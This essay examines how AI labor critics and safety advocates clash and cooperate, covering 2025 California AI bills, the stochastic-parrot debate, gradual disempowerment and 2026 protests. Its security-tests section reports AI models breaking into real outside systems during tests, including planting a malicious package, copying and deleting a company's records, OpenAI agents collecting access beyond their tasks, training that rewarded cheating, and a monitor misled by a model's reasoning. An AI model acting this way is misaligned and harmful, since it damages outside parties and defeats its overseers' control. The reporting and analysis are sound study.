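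In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. He vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. He also signed one bill on children's use of chatbots and vetoed a stricter one. The legislature passed all four bills, so SB 7 didn't fail for lack of legislative time. Newsom objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses that use ordinary tools. Employers across the state also had more reason to fight SB 7, which would have applied to them, than SB 53, which applies to a handful of AI companies.

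A labor critic could reply that signing SB 53 let Newsom look tough on AI while he vetoed the bill that unions wanted. That kind of crowding out wouldn't depend on time, and two years of one governor's decisions can't rule it out. But other states have passed both kinds of law without an obvious trade. New York enacted rules for AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, in the spring of 2025, and its legislature passed the RAISE Act that June. SB 53 and an Illinois law against employers using AI in ways that discriminate both took effect on January 1, 2026.

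These cases include a summit dominated by talk of extinction, but no clear example of a safety bill that prevented a labor bill from passing. But bills that nobody had time to write would not appear among them. Nathalie Maréchal's complaint about fellowships is more relevant to those bills, since policy staff may influence what lawmakers work on before anyone votes. Still, a politician can take up both causes, as Senator Bernie Sanders has by proposing to ban superintelligence while campaigning on jobs.

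## Is the danger the machine or its owners?

Labor critics and AI safety advocates appeal to the many Americans who fear both unemployment and extinction, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Most labor critics say that AI does only what people build and direct it to do, so the danger lies with its owners. On that view, better owners or stricter rules for them would solve the problem. Safety advocates say that an AI system can pursue ends nobody chose, so even a careful, well-meaning workers' cooperative could build one that kills people.

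### How evidence could count

No evidence can disprove either claim if it is stated loosely. A labor critic can trace every disaster to a person, because somebody designed, trained and switched on the system. A safety advocate can describe any fault, even a spelling checker repeatedly changing someone's surname, as a system pursuing a goal nobody chose.

The critics' claim can be tested if it means that clear instructions and ordinary precautions are enough to prevent harm the owners don't want. A system would count against this claim if it carried on after learning that nobody had authorized its actions, or if it defeated precautions a competent engineer considered adequate.

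Safety advocates can make their claim testable by predicting that a system will keep working toward a result nobody asked for and find new routes when blocked. The claim would look weaker if systems always stopped once they had good evidence that they were doing harm, or if they misbehaved only to finish a task someone had given them.

People can also choose the end while the system chooses the means. Suppose a company tells a model to solve a puzzle, and the model breaks into a stranger's computer to get the answer. No person chose the break-in, but the model is still working on the task it was given. Most of the evidence from 2026 is of this kind. This evidence is relevant to the extinction argument, in which a system gathers money and computing power because they help it achieve some other goal.

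Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concluded that predictions of AI escaping human control can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. That is fair for a superintelligence nobody has built, but researchers can test how today's systems behave. Bareis and colleagues also collected the papers in September 2024, well before the most relevant incidents.

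Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discussed the investment, chips, data centers and corporate power that AI depends on. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. The omission is serious because each of those dependencies gives people a way to slow or stop AI. Their account of the politics is less reliable. They list Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to the White House helped put extinction at the center of US policymaking, although he is one of the largest donors to the campaign against AI regulation.

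### The stochastic parrot

The best-known argument that AI systems have no goals of their own comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two coauthors. Gebru was helping to lead Google's AI ethics team when she worked on the paper. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees, and she left in the dispute that followed. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

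"Stochastic" means governed by probability. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to go together, then produces likely sequences of words. According to the paper, it does this without reference to what the words mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds. Readers supply the meaning, because people normally assume that whoever writes a fluent sentence is trying to tell them something.

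The paper was mainly about practical dangers that could arise even if the models were useful. Fluent text could mislead people, and a model trained on the internet would repeat the internet's prejudices. Training ever-larger models also used a lot of energy and money. The paper recommended that researchers consider the energy and money needed before they start, and that they choose and document their data carefully.

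Later, people often used the phrase to make a stronger claim, that a system which only recombines text can't produce anything new or important. This claim was easier to believe in 2021. Developers have since added training that rewards a model for correct answers, so it no longer learns only from how people have put words together.

### What AI did in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backward. The journalist Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result came on a Sunday afternoon and that checkers confirmed it by the next morning. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used one of the company's models to settle a $1 million prize problem about the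 equations of fluid flow. One mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared this to the computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the distribution of the prime numbers depends on where a certain function equals zero. His hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

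The proof is 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read. Alpöge wrote it up in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

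These results refute the claim that AI systems only recombine text to no effect. The 2021 paper warned that readers would mistake fluent text for meaningful text. But a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however convincing the text sounds.

Philip Ball calls extinction warnings a distraction, but he describes the proof as a milestone, and not only for mathematics. According to the introduction to his essay, people still have to interpret and explain what a proof means (Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*).

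A defender of the parrot view could say that Claude only manipulated symbols, and that mathematicians supplied the meaning when they wrote the statement. The proof doesn't settle whether that is true, but it makes the argument less reassuring. If a system with no understanding can prove the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can infer from its lack of understanding what it will be unable to do next.

The results also don't show that Claude has aims, since Alpöge chose the problem. A system could solve every open question in mathematics without wanting anything, just like a calculator.

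Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work either. Bareis and colleagues cite researchers who object to inferring general ability from a narrow test. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and no program can check in the same way whether someone is running a hospital well. But a program can often check whether a hacking attempt has worked, and AI systems became very good at hacking in 2026 too.

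### The security tests

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic published this assessment of the four cases in September:

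| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database. | The most serious case. The model disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. | The model recognized that the company was real but didn't check whether it had permission. |
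| An internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped. | The model wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and stopped when it found its mistake. |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. | Probably no worse than the others, but Anthropic had not yet studied it as closely. |

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret them. Its first search also missed the fourth case. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

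### The case for corporate negligence

Gebru called OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face "a masterclass in branding and marketing". *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Gebru had expected somebody to go to prison. She complained that the press was instead writing about "rogue" models and "not what OpenAI just did".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. In her view, OpenAI avoids responsibility and makes its models look unstoppable by crediting them with intent. Ball reports a similar argument from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test, and its staff could have shut the models down at any time if they had been paying attention.

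OpenAI's own report supports much of this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at the company noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from inside their test environments, and testing continued after an alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Anthropic also accepts much of the blame for its own four incidents. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense when it needed several. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

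Some safety advocates blame the companies too. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighborhood. He said people would respond by demanding accountability and stronger protection against the next spill, not by admiring the chemical.

### The case that the model discounted evidence

Anthropic's account was at first close to the critics'. On July 30 it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in the reasoning they wrote while working on a problem. The company later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now thinks the incidents also revealed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm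 for the sake of a narrow task.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the original evidence, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

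Words like "biased" and "reckless" normally describe people, and Ball objects to using such language for software. He notes that a report OpenAI commissioned described its software agents as "recruiters" and "coordinators", as though they were staff, and quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that nobody described the corporation as an investigator with ethical duties. But Anthropic found that the same model interpreted the same evidence differently when it was in the middle of a task, and that finding doesn't depend on the words used to describe it.

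Models also differed from one another in the same kind of test. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. If a badly built test fully explained the behavior, the models should have behaved much more alike. The percentages themselves mean less than the differences between them, because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior and some models correctly said their surroundings were fake.

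### Why both can be true

Anthropic trained all of these models, so a fault in a model doesn't clear the company of blame. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than its staff could check them. Some exercises let a model earn its reward by cheating. The company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises it was using, but a few faulty ones got through later.

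Anthropic suspects that faults like these contributed to the incidents. To see what such faults could do, its researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 exercises that rewarded or allowed cheating. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, this version attacked a mock Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This is good evidence that careless training can make a model more likely to attack outsiders. It doesn't prove that careless training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says it never found a single root cause.

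OpenAI's account also combines the two explanations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and that its training had reinforced complex forms of cheating. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face, but the company had rewarded them for similar behavior and then failed to monitor them.

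Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also argues that the labs are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control them. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was answering readers who insisted that the only intent came from the person who wrote the prompt. Their objection explains why OpenAI is to blame, but it doesn't help an engineer predict which computer the model will enter next.

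Newport argues that no agent went rogue, because OpenAI had built these systems to get around restrictions and break into servers. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the same incident the first cyberattack that AI "conceived, designed, and executed". Newport is describing the systems' skills, which OpenAI gave them, while Toner is describing how they used those skills on a target that nobody had assigned.

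The incidents count against the strongest form of each claim. Khlaaf's view that basic precautions are enough fits Anthropic's four cases fairly well. It fits less well with a fifth, which the British government's AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorized actions, so the problem wasn't a failure to seal the test off from the internet. Monitoring can also fail. Some of Anthropic's existing monitors would have caught the original Mythos 5 incident, but one would probably have missed it because the model's written reasoning led that monitor to conclude that nothing real was happening.

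The safety advocates' claim also goes beyond most of the evidence. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. One model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. OpenAI's incident comes closer to a model pursuing a goal nobody chose, because some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. But OpenAI shut the tests down once it understood what was going on, so the incident is evidence that models can break into a company while nobody is watching, not that nobody could switch them off. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to this hack, and Ball reasonably found that a thin answer.

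It is hard to say how far away that is. Unlike a chemical in a spill, a model can search for weak points in its containment. The better it gets at finding them, the more its owners have to get right, and the companies' performance in 2026 gives little reason to trust them with a harder job. Ball says the real dispute is about framing, not probabilities. That is true of the argument over blame, but whether ordinary security will keep working against more capable models doesn't depend on framing.

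### Why a bad tool can still cost jobs

Some labor critics argue both that AI works badly and that it threatens a great many jobs. These claims look inconsistent, and both can be true only if employers choose to use AI even though it works badly. If AI instead threatens jobs because it works well, the critics have a harder time dismissing safety advocates' forecasts, since a system that can do the work of managers, programmers and scientists has many of the abilities the extinction argument requires.

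The critics answer that bad automation displaces people too. Merchant's illustrators, for example, lost work to pictures that were clearly worse than theirs.

Bad automation can be worse for workers than good automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but add little to productivity. Suppose a call center pays a worker $20 an hour and switches to software that costs $19. The worker loses $20 an hour and the company saves $1, which is too little to cut prices much or pay for new jobs elsewhere. If the software cost $2, the worker would lose just as much, but the company would save $18. Spending some of that money might create other work.

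This answer removes the inconsistency for many jobs, but not all. Bad automation spreads where mistakes have minor consequences or customers have nowhere else to go. An airline couldn't replace its pilots with software that was 70% as good, and a law firm that lost cases because of its software would soon lose its clients. So employers' choices can explain falling pay and many layoffs even if AI stays mediocre, but they can't easily explain how AI would take most jobs, a forecast that depends on AI becoming very capable.

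A labor critic can accept the Riemann proof, expect AI to keep improving, and still say that the danger comes from its owners. But then she needs a reason other than AI's weakness to think that owners will keep control of such capable systems, and the 2026 security tests make that harder to argue. She would also have to answer safety researchers who fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of society even if no machine has aims of its own.

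## Arguments that connect job loss to loss of human control

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, employers first replace workers with AI, as the labor critics fear, and people eventually lose control of society, as the safety movement fears. The intelligence curse and accumulative risk are related arguments that connect these dangers in other ways.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four coauthors set out the first argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Krueger later spoke on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel. They start from the reasons governments and companies serve people at all. Voters and customers can punish those that don't, but governments and companies also need people to do the work, pay the taxes, serve in the army and accept the rules. AI could remove that need in stages:

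1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more roles, including management, art and companionship as well as ordinary labor.
2. Companies and governments that use it gain an advantage. According to *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a follow-up essay on LessWrong, those who resist the pressure to cut people out will eventually lose their place to those who don't.
3. People earn less, so what they want has less influence on what the economy produces.
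4. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and it becomes harder for them to notice what they are losing or agree to resist it.
5. A government that runs on AI and taxes AI companies needs little from its citizens and has less reason to listen to them.

Each loss makes the next harder to resist. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that no longer needs them is less likely to protect their incomes. The competition in the second step eventually affects the winners too, because an executive who insists on making her own decisions could lose to a rival who leaves them to AI.

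A group can lose power without becoming miserable. Many aristocrats remained comfortable after losing influence during the Industrial Revolution, and the people who replaced them needed food, courts and peace as much as they did. An economy run by AI, however, might not need the things that keep people alive.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten the institutions' power by voting or revolting. For example, a government funded by income tax gains from building schools and roads because they make its citizens more productive.

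Oil weakens the first reason, because a government funded by oil revenue needs only enough workers to get the oil to the ports. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the poverty and bad government that often follow. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes some labor to extract. They say that parents might still want human teachers, but that nobody in power would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

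Their evidence includes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterward. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Yet Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

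These cases suggest that oil money removes one reason to look after people, and that how people are treated then depends on whether the other reason remains. Drago and Laine largely agree, but they expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt hopeless, which would leave democracy as the main protection.

They also suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the United States, income and payroll taxes brought in 84% of revenue in 2023, according to Butterick in *Extinction-level capitalism*. A government that relies on these taxes has a strong motive to prevent mass layoffs, at least until AI companies pay enough tax to replace what it would lose from wages.

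### How a strike could lose its force

A strike shows how the chain might work in practice. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An insurance company employs 1,000 claims handlers, all in one union, and pays each of them $200 a day. Their work brings in $500,000 a day. If they strike, the company loses that income but saves $200,000 in wages, so each day costs it $300,000. Now suppose it can switch on AI during a strike, at almost no cost, to do part of the work:

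| Share of the work AI can do | Income lost per day | Wages saved per day | Cost of the strike to the company per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 30% | $350,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 60% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 (a gain) |

A strike stops hurting the company when AI can do 60% of the work, even though the company still needs people for the other 40%. So a union can lose its main source of bargaining power well before AI can replace all its members.

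When AI reaches 60% and the union's contract expires, the company lays off 600 people. At $50,000 a year each, it saves $30 million in wages. If the government taxes wages and profits alike at 20%, it loses $6 million from the workers and collects $6 million more from the company. The government's income hasn't changed, but it now depends on one company for money that used to come from 600 citizens, and the company can threaten to move abroad. The union has also lost 60% of its dues, so it has less to spend on lobbying for limits on AI.

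The argument could still fail at several steps. The 600 workers might find equally good jobs elsewhere, unless AI is doing those too. If the law requires a licensed person to sign every claim, a strike would stop the whole business even when AI does 90% of the work. Each remaining employee would then have more bargaining power.

The step from economic to political weakness is the least certain, because the 600 workers keep their votes. Retired people do little paid work, but governments pay their pensions partly because they vote. Butterick quotes the unnamed chief executive of an AI company as saying that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". If that is right, votes alone won't protect people for long. But no modern democracy has yet had a majority of citizens whose work nobody needed, so there is no direct evidence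 either way.

### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Companies have resisted the taxes that a basic income would require. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed people's trust in institutions and in one another. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People can't agree on what is happening, governments are too busy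 at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Job loss doesn't cause this collapse on its own, but it leaves many people poor and angry when the collapse comes. The ending also differs from Kulveit's, in which the economy could keep growing while people lose their influence over it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a safety research paper, describes a more direct route, in which people who lose their jobs can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that managing this risk would in large part mean meeting people's basic needs, which would make unemployment benefits partly a safety measure.

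Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so Covid-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are permanent. She also argues that researchers should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. That advice makes sense even if a collapse would not be permanent, because a month-long blackout would be much worse in a society that was already poor and distrustful.

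### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe people who hardly fight back. He says both accounts contain many feedback loops that make things worse but almost none that slow the process down. He thinks such passivity is unlikely given history, and cites the Luddites, the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than the textile workers did. Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also expects the results to differ between countries, with European welfare states perhaps coping better than the United States.

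This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but his examples don't show that resistance would succeed. The British government used about 12,000 troops to crush the Luddites, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The government also depended on soldiers who could in principle have refused to fight. Kulveit and his coauthors expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt, and those forces would depend on fewer people who could refuse.

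The Hollywood writers won because studios still needed them. People therefore have the best chance of stopping gradual disempowerment early, while their work is still needed. At that stage, however, the damage is still small, and many people may see no reason to strike.

### Whether labor critics accept the connection

Some labor critics already make much the same argument. Butterick is a designer and lawyer who helped bring the first lawsuits over the use of creative work to train generative AI. He believes AI will slowly corrode democracy even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it, because people who lose their economic importance will lose their political importance too. He compares AI to the mechanical tomato harvester, which only large growers could afford. California went from about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.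 He rejects what he calls the "Skynet fallacy", the habit of imagining AI risk as a science fiction film. He considers human extinction as remote as a lightning strike and compares the loss of democracy to a cancer.

Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) mentions *Gradual Disempowerment* among the predictions that people are tempted to dismiss as hype, but urges the left to prepare for serious job losses.

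Labor critics could fairly say they already knew much of this. In 2023, Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work* argued that AI's effect on workers would depend on the balance of power between the capitalist and working classes. New Labor Forum has described employers using AI to undermine workers' bargaining power. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin that the designers of the first computers already had labor discipline in mind.

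In these accounts one class gains at another's expense, whereas Kulveit and his coauthors write about humanity losing power to AI. A Marxist might object that most people never had much power, and that the shareholders who would gain are human too. Drago and Laine come closer to the Marxist view because they expect the owners of AI, land and energy to take most of the wealth, but they write about "powerful actors" and "regular people" rather than classes.

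*Gradual Disempowerment* does more than remove class from the old argument, however, because it predicts that the owners will eventually lose control too. This is a problem for critics who want to change who owns AI. According to another essay in Jacobin, what automation does to people "depends on who owns the robots". But a worker-owned company would face the same competition as any other, and might also have to choose between giving decisions to AI and going out of business. Democratic ownership would prevent this only if it covered enough of the economy to limit competition.

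Some labor economists reject the starting point. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that blaming technology for inequality diverts attention from the real cause, employers' excessive power. Their employer, the Economic Policy Institute, has since made a similar case with the AFL-CIO's technology institute in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which says workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI.

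Bivens and Zipperer think that technology's effect on workers depends on who has power, while Kulveit and his coauthors think that technology will itself determine who has power. In the insurance example, both could be right at different times. When AI can do 30% of the work, a strike still costs the company $150,000 a day, and better labor law could make up for much of the leverage workers have lost. When AI can do 80%, the right to strike gives workers little leverage, and they would have to rely on their votes.

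Transformer reports that many writers on the left deny that AI can think or understand language. If those limits keep AI from replacing many people, the argument that job loss will lead to loss of human control fails at its first step. Others see no need to extend the argument beyond job loss. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, published on December 3, 2026, calls the AI industry already a disaster for workers, whether it booms or collapses.

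### Whether safety and pause advocates accept it

Safety researchers developed much of this argument, and it had reached a general audience by October 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". But people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone soon have less reason to worry about a slow loss of human control.

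When Drago and Laine posted *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one reader had "trouble worrying about job replacement". He argued that AI able to do every job could also make weapons, and that companies would then build a superintelligence they couldn't control. The reply was that the curse will indeed never happen if misaligned AI kills everyone in 2027, but that otherwise people will need protection from whoever controls the AI. He also complained that the series avoided mentioning extinction. The answer was that the series was mainly for people outside LessWrong, and that its argument for safety work depended only on the risk of a catastrophe, not on extinction.

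Another reader thought economic pressure was too weak and slow to matter much. He expected that if people lost control without a rogue AI, the cause would be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs most people, and that economic pressure could work quickly if AI progress is fast.

These are individual readers, so they are weak evidence of what pause advocates in general think. They disagree with the series largely about timing. If superintelligence arrives months after AI can do most jobs, governments will have little time to stop needing their citizens. If human bottlenecks slow AI down, as Nathan Lambert expects, that process could last decades.

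A pause advocate who accepts the argument would also have to care about deployment. If governments halted AI development when AI could do 60% of the claims handlers' work, 400 of them would keep their jobs, but the company could still lay off the other 600.

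## What happened when the two groups acted together

In 2026 safety advocates, labor critics and unions began working together without settling any of these arguments. They marched in London, signed a joint declaration and shared a stage in Washington. They also backed candidates for Congress, often on opposite sides.

### The London march

PauseAI's main partner for the march on February 28, 2026 was Pull the Plug, a British group only a few months old. According to Transformer, Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded it with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually picked by lottery, would hear evidence and decide how companies may develop AI.

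That demand suits a coalition because it specifies who should decide without specifying the outcome. A neo-Luddite critic who objects that nobody asked the public could accept most of what an assembly chose, but a pause advocate who expects superintelligence to kill everyone couldn't accept a vote to keep building it.

The marchers walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, then gathered in small groups to discuss their concerns. About 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen.

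PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. Outside Meta, the host asked questions that anyone there could answer, whatever they thought about extinction. He or she asked whether people trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time.

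The marchers had come for different reasons. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many people brought up data centers and water. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several protests against data centers that weekend, supported the march. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but worried about later models. "I'm not a luddite," he said, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

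The speeches caused the trouble, because Phil Hazelden thought they focused too much on big technology companies and another marcher thought they focused too much on extinction. Lurken had hoped to avoid this conflict. She told Transformer that the two kinds of danger "don't have to be played out against each other", but she also described the extinction scenarios as less likely, and PauseAI's leaders don't describe them that way.

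In October, Pull the Plug published the article in which Jones dismisses the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger as criti-hype. Jones is a freelance writer, so he doesn't necessarily speak for the group. He also calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and mentions rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure. He complains that exaggeration stops people from believing in such dangers.

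Still, the article ends by inviting readers to another march, so Pull the Plug was recruiting with a text that treats the central fear of PauseAI, its partner in February, as industry self-promotion. A PauseAI supporter who signed up could expect to feel much as Hazelden had.

### San Francisco: a narrow demand and a broader message

Three weeks after the London march, on March 21, about 200 people joined Stop the AI Race in San Francisco. Understanding AI called it the largest AI safety protest in US history. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, avoided a broad coalition. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he wrote. He wanted a demand that people inside the AI companies could support, so he asked each company to commit to a pause that would begin only if all the others paused too.

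Trazzi had already made this demand of Google DeepMind. In September 2025 he and another activist, Denys Sheremet, held a hunger strike outside its office for two and a half weeks, and stopped for health reasons before the company had promised anything. Four months later a journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined it, and he answered, "I think so." Trazzi counts that as a success, but the answer committed Hassabis to little because the other companies had not agreed to pause.

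Most of the people Understanding AI's reporter met at the San Francisco protest mainly feared that AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Several speakers talked instead about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, and Trazzi and others were excited to have "Bernie on our side". But safety activists organized this protest and some people from outside the movement joined them, whereas both groups organized the London march.

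Turnout doesn't show which approach works better. Earlier safety protests in the United States had drawn about 25 people, and Trazzi's protest, with its narrow demand, drew roughly eight times as many. The broad London march grew by a similar factor from the few dozen people of the previous summer. Both organizers benefited from months of alarming news about AI, which may have mattered more than their choice of message.

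Another San Francisco group, Stop AI, changed its message to attract more people. It grew out of PauseAI in 2024, when two activists wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI and chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". After the group elected a new leader in the fall of 2025, it also began to talk about job loss, surveillance and autonomous weapons (Morgan, 2026). The leader had noticed that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

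The change contributed to a split. One of the founders, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November. According to the new leader, the founder came back to ask for access to the group's money and hit him when he refused. Stop AI expelled the founder. Friends said he had been under great stress, so the episode is weak evidence of how a broader message affects groups in general.

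Wynd Kaufmyn, who now helps run Stop AI, met its founders at a protest in support of Palestine. She says the problem with AI exists because corporations run the world and don't care what happens to people. Brian Merchant could have made the same argument, although Stop AI began by warning about extinction.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On March 4, 2026, four days after the London march, the Future of Life Institute and its partners announced a declaration that set out what such a coalition might want. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes 34 principles in five groups: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. The specific demands include:

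- a ban on treating AI systems as legal persons
- labels on content that AI has generated
- criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists an unusually varied group of endorsers. The organizations include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI, ControlAI, the conservative think tank Institute for Family Studies and several religious groups. The individual signers include the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

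Two of the demands address Emily Bender's complaint that talk of dangerous machines hides the people who build them. Criminal liability would expose those people to prosecution, and a ban on legal personhood for AI would stop a company from arguing that the AI was responsible. A safety advocate can support both demands because an executive who risks prison has a reason to be careful.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also used a phrase that covers both fears. He said the companies were in a "race to replace", since a superintelligence could by definition do every human job. His explanation was about jobs, and a union member can take "replace" that way, but a pause advocate can take it to mean the end of humanity.

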